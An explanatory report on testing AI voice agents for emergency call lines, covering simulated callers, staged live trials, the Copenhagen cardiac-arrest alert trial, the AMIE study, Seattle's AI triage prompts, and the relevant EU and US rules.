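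A better check is whether simulated callers make the same mistakes as real ones. In the Perth recordings, many people said "yes" when the call-taker asked if a gasping patient was breathing. An operator could put that question to a simulated caller in hundreds of simulated cardiac arrests. If it nearly always replies that the breathing is abnormal, its answers are too accurate to test an agent properly. This is hard to avoid because the simulator is given the diagnosis and must answer as if it weren't, while a real caller is trying to work out what is wrong.

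A simulated caller's reactions to the agent are even less trustworthy. If it agrees to start CPR after hearing "we're going to do CPR", that is the language model's prediction of what a caller would say, which is no evidence that the wording works on people. An actor can sound frightened, and a volunteer can react honestly to the agent's tone, but neither has anything to lose by ignoring the agent.

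A failure in simulation therefore deserves more weight than a success. If the agent misses a heart attack because a simulated caller blames a pulled muscle, it could miss a real one for the same reason, and the operator can fix the fault before anyone gets hurt. Even if the agent catches all 300 simulated emergencies, the 3 ÷ n rule applies only to emergencies like those in the test and doesn't account for callers who hang up when they hear a synthetic voice. To measure how often that happens, the operator needs real callers, with a human ready to take over.

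## Trials with real callers and the rules before launch

An operator can limit the risk of testing its agent on real callers by giving the agent control in stages and deciding beforehand which results would stop each stage.

| Stage | What to measure | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the agent processes live calls, but nobody hears it | Undertriage, checked against hospital records; calls the software fails to process | More missed emergencies than the limit set in advance |
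| Live calls with a clinician listening | How often the clinician cuts in; hang-ups; what callers think they should do next | One instruction that could have caused serious harm |
| Limited launch on low-risk calls | Hang-ups; repeat calls; time to reach a human | One emergency that the agent failed to transfer, or longer waits than before |
| Randomised comparison | All of the above, and whether callers follow the advice | More serious harm in the agent's group than an independent committee will accept |

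A busy line will eventually have single failures, so stopping in the two middle stages means pausing until someone finds the cause.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives audio from real calls and chooses a disposition, while staff handle the calls without knowing what it chose. Unlike replaying recordings, this tests whether the software can handle live traffic and the current mix of callers. But callers are answering the call-taker's questions, not the agent's, so shadow mode tests the agent's speech recognition and choice of disposition better than its ability to hold a conversation.

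A silent trial, in which the agent processes real calls but no caller hears it, can show whether the agent's confidence drops on the calls it gets wrong. The trial can't measure how confident the agent sounds to callers, but the operator can save the audio the agent would have played and use it in a listening test with volunteers.

Staff decisions are a poor standard for judging whether an agent is right. If a nurse misses a heart attack and the agent agrees with her, a simple comparison would count the call as a success even though both are wrong. Only hospital records or a disease register can show what was wrong with the patient.

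### An accurate alert that changed little

Copenhagen's emergency service has tested an AI that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls, both on past recordings and in a live trial. The software transcribes the call and estimates, every second, the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that the retrospective test covered 108,607 calls. The software detected 84.1% of the arrests and correctly classified 97.3% of the other calls as not involving one. It detected more arrests than the dispatchers had, but raised slightly more false alarms.

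Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested whether this helped dispatchers. From September 2018 to December 2019, dispatchers saw an alert on a random half of the calls in which the software suspected an arrest. On the other half, the software logged the alert but hid it, as in shadow mode. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software had correctly suspected an arrest.

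| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognise it | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

The software was as accurate live as it had been on recordings, but the differences in recognition and CPR instructions could be due to chance. Most importantly, dispatchers who saw the alert took about as long to recognise the arrest as those who didn't see it (last row).

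The trial was too small to detect a gain of 3 or 4 percentage points, which would save lives, so it doesn't prove that alerts are useless. The researchers had planned for a gain of 10 points, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have fallen short. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect of alerts on recognition between about 2 points worse and 7 points better.

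Dispatchers had some reason to ignore the alerts, because they saw them one at a time and 82% of those assigned to be shown were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool also gave no explanation for its predictions. Still, obeying every alert would have caught 54 more arrests while requiring 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each arrest. That would be worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as an unneeded response, and most people would probably say it is.

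A voice agent could run into the same problem with callers. Even if its developers improve its calibration and choose better hedges, callers might still do what they had already planned. Callers may also follow the agent's advice more readily than Danish dispatchers followed alerts, because callers have no medical training to weigh against it. The operator has to measure what callers do, since that can't be inferred from the agent's accuracy.

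The software in the trial was also down so often that it processed only 169,049 of 226,130 calls, about three-quarters. A voice agent that unreliable would need staff ready to answer the rest. In 32 of the calls with hidden alerts, the software detected a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher never recognised. Hiding the alerts was defensible while nobody knew whether they helped. An operator running its agent in shadow mode should decide in advance whether a supervisor will see the most urgent warnings, even though showing them would weaken the comparison with staff.

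### A clinician who can cut in

In the next stage, callers hear the agent while a clinician listens and can take over. The closest published example used typed chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE then suggested possible causes for them to discuss with their doctor.

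A physician watched every conversation live by screen-sharing, out of the patient's sight, and had to step in for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- significant distress caused by the conversation;
- a risk of clinical harm;
- a request from the patient to stop.

Afterwards the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment to check that the supervision was working.

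No conversation met the criteria for stopping. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 calls a day on a line that takes 1,000. The supervisors spoke up in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as still to come. Two of the three concerned urgency, which matters most on a phone line, so an operator should log every supervisor remark as well as every stopped conversation.

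AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know who had produced each plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as those of the patients' own clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective. Patients were satisfied, and their attitudes to AI improved. These results don't show whether patients understood how certain its diagnoses were. As in Copenhagen, useful output didn't always reach the person who needed it. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians said they had had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit.

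These patients were also much safer to test on than emergency callers. Clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care, and the study excluded anyone whose main language wasn't English or who had a mental health complaint. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a faster version of the model because replies had become slow, so the results cover two systems. An emergency line that changes its model during a trial should return at least to testing with simulated calls.

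By phone, the clinician has less time to react. If the agent says "you can stay at home" and the caller hangs up, the clinician can no longer cut in. The agent could wait for the clinician's approval before giving any low-urgency disposition. Clinicians may also stop paying close attention after dozens of uneventful calls. The operator can check for this by mixing in simulated callers and planting mistakes in the agent's replies.

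This stage is the first chance to measure how confident the agent sounds to callers who are really worried. Before correcting anything, the clinician can ask, "What did it tell you to do, and how likely did it make a serious illness sound?" If callers repeatedly took "probably a virus" to mean the danger had passed, the operator should change the wording before going further, even if every disposition was right.

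### A limited launch

Next, the agent can answer a few types of low-risk call alone, such as noise complaints, with fixed triggers for a transfer. The label on a call is only a rough guide to its risk. Two people had to leave the AMIE study during the chat because their concerns, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, differed from the reason on their booking. Callers to a non-emergency line can also turn out to have a different concern from the one on the label.

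Operators can learn little about how people react to medical doubt from calls about parties and parking, but they can learn whether callers accept an agent that admits what it doesn't know. The operator should record the exact moment of every hang-up. If many people hang up after "I'm an AI assistant", they are objecting to talking to a machine. Those who hang up after "I can't say when an officer will get there" may have their answer or may have given up, and the operator could find out which by calling back a sample of them.

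Repeat calls are ambiguous too. Someone who rings back after ten minutes with the same question probably didn't understand or believe the agent, but a health-line caller who rings back because a warning sign appeared has done what the agent asked. Counting both as failures would penalise good safety-netting.

The operator should measure how long callers wait for a human, from the caller's request or the first danger sign until a person speaks. A few very long waits may barely change the average, so the operator should also report the slowest 5%.

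### A randomised comparison

A limited launch has no fair comparison group because staff take the harder calls, so the agent's results will look good even if it performs worse than staff. Randomly assigning callers to the agent or to staff solves this. To show that the agent's undertriage rate is no more than half a percentage point above a staff rate of 1%, a trial would need about 4,900 callers in each group, assuming the two rates are equal and accepting a one-in-five chance of an inconclusive result.

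The analysis has to include everyone assigned to the agent, including those who hung up during its first sentence. Blomberg and colleagues could exclude most of their randomised calls because they were studying confirmed cardiac arrests, and the alert couldn't affect whether the patient's heart had stopped. But a voice agent can drive callers away, and if the trial excludes them, losing more of the sceptical callers will make the agent look better.

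A second kind of trial would give every caller the same agent and randomise only the wording or the tone. Staff choose their words to suit the caller, but software can assign "this could be your heart" or "I can't rule out your heart" at random and deliver it the same way every time. If 62% of callers follow advice, as in the pooled studies of nurse lines, detecting a rise to 67% would take about 1,430 callers in each group. Both versions should be safe in clinicians' judgment, which rules out testing a falsely certain voice on real patients.

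The trial should report how many callers followed the advice, with separate figures for those who turned out to need urgent care and those who didn't, because some callers are right to ignore it. An independent committee should review the results partway through and stop the trial if one trial group is suffering more serious harm than another.

### Seattle's prompts to dispatchers

Seattle's fire department put an AI into use on live 911 calls without a public evaluation. It first used the software, made by the Danish company Corti, to check completed calls. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that in December 2023 the software began listening to all medical 911 calls and prompting dispatchers to send some of the calls to a nurse line in Texas. The software doesn't speak to callers, and dispatchers can ignore its prompts without penalty.

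A city technology officer had warned the department in a 2019 memo that AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but these apparently led to almost no action, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). In November 2026, after the memo came to light, experts called on the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

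The department's figures show that the prompts coincided with a 32% rise in calls sent to the nurse line, not the 50% rise reported in a Corti press release. Seattle's dispatchers seem to have acted on the prompts, whereas Copenhagen's barely responded to theirs. The Seattle prompts suggested diverting a minor case from a busy service, which may be easier to accept than a warning that is usually false. But there was no control group, so other changes may explain some of the rise. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, had hoped that dispatchers would also become more consistent with one another, but they didn't. He still told a 2025 symposium that the system was validated and should be extended to more serious calls.

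More diversions are good only if those callers didn't need an ambulance quickly, and the city can't tell whether they did. In 2022 it exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from its time standards and stopped tracking them. According to her estate's lawsuit, Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for one that year despite calling 911 back several times, and later died without receiving care. Her case predates the AI prompts, but they now send more people into the same untracked queue. Officials told a council hearing, without giving details, that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*).

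A useful public evaluation would have to answer several questions:

1. How many of the callers diverted after a prompt needed hospital treatment within two days, compared with similar callers whose dispatchers saw no prompt?
2. Does that figure differ by accent, language, disability or race? Detecting a difference between 2% and 4% would take about 1,140 diverted callers from each of the two groups compared.
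3. How long did diverted callers wait for a nurse and then for any ambulance?
4. How often did dispatchers follow a prompt that was wrong?
5. Did callers understand that no ambulance was on its way?

The last question is how much confidence callers hear in what they are told. A caller who hears "I'm transferring you to a nurse" from a 911 dispatcher may think that help is coming, or that nothing is seriously wrong. The evaluators should also be independent. Sayre co-authored the Copenhagen trial, which lists him at the University of Washington, so the city should say who at the university is doing the evaluation.

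The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot of another Corti product, which transcribes what paramedics and patients say. Crews tell patients about the software, and patients can refuse it. Callers got no such notice about the 911 prompts, which can affect whether someone gets an ambulance at all. Beekman reported in June that the city also hadn't reviewed the prompts under its surveillance ordinance.

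### What the law requires

Under Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, AI systems are high-risk if they evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priority, or triage emergency patients. Developers must manage the risks, test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and design it so that people can oversee it without relying on it too much. An agent that only logs noise complaints may fall outside the high-risk category.

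The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the systems in Annex III, so an operator should check the current legal text for the dates. A separate article requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious, which it often isn't on the phone.

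Whether American law regulates a voice agent as a medical device depends partly on who receives its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software, but only if it supports a health professional who can review the reasons for its recommendation. An agent that advises callers directly doesn't fit that exemption. It may still avoid a full review because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said it doesn't intend to enforce device rules for some low-risk software, including symptom checklists that suggest when to see a doctor.

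State laws mostly concern disclosure and therapy:

- California requires clinics and other health facilities that use generative AI to give patients clinical information to say so. In audio, the notice must come at the start and the end, and patients must learn how to reach a human. A police dispatch centre would probably fall outside this law.
- Illinois passed a law in 2025 that stops AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. It exempts peer support, which leaves some doubt about how it applies to a crisis line staffed by volunteers.
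- Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

Emergency-communications standards mostly cover speed and procedure. NENA's 2020 call-processing standard sets a target of answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. A voice agent could answer every call within 15 seconds and still leave callers with the wrong idea of their risk.

None of these rules specifically requires an operator to test how sure callers think the agent is. The FDA's human factors guidance comes closest. Where a mistake in using a device could cause serious harm, it advises manufacturers to test whether representative users can carry out the critical tasks, with at least 15 people from each user group. For a voice agent, understanding "call back if the rash stops fading" would be a sensible critical task. But the guidance isn't binding, and it matters mainly for products the FDA reviews. A test with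 15 listeners might reveal a badly confusing sentence. But if their risk estimates vary as much as in the earlier invented example, the average could be off by about 8 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to detect a 7-point gap.

An emergency centre buying an agent can write a listening test into the contract, with a limit on false reassurance, without waiting for regulators to require one. The contract can also require the vendor to repeat the test whenever the model, the voice or the script changes.
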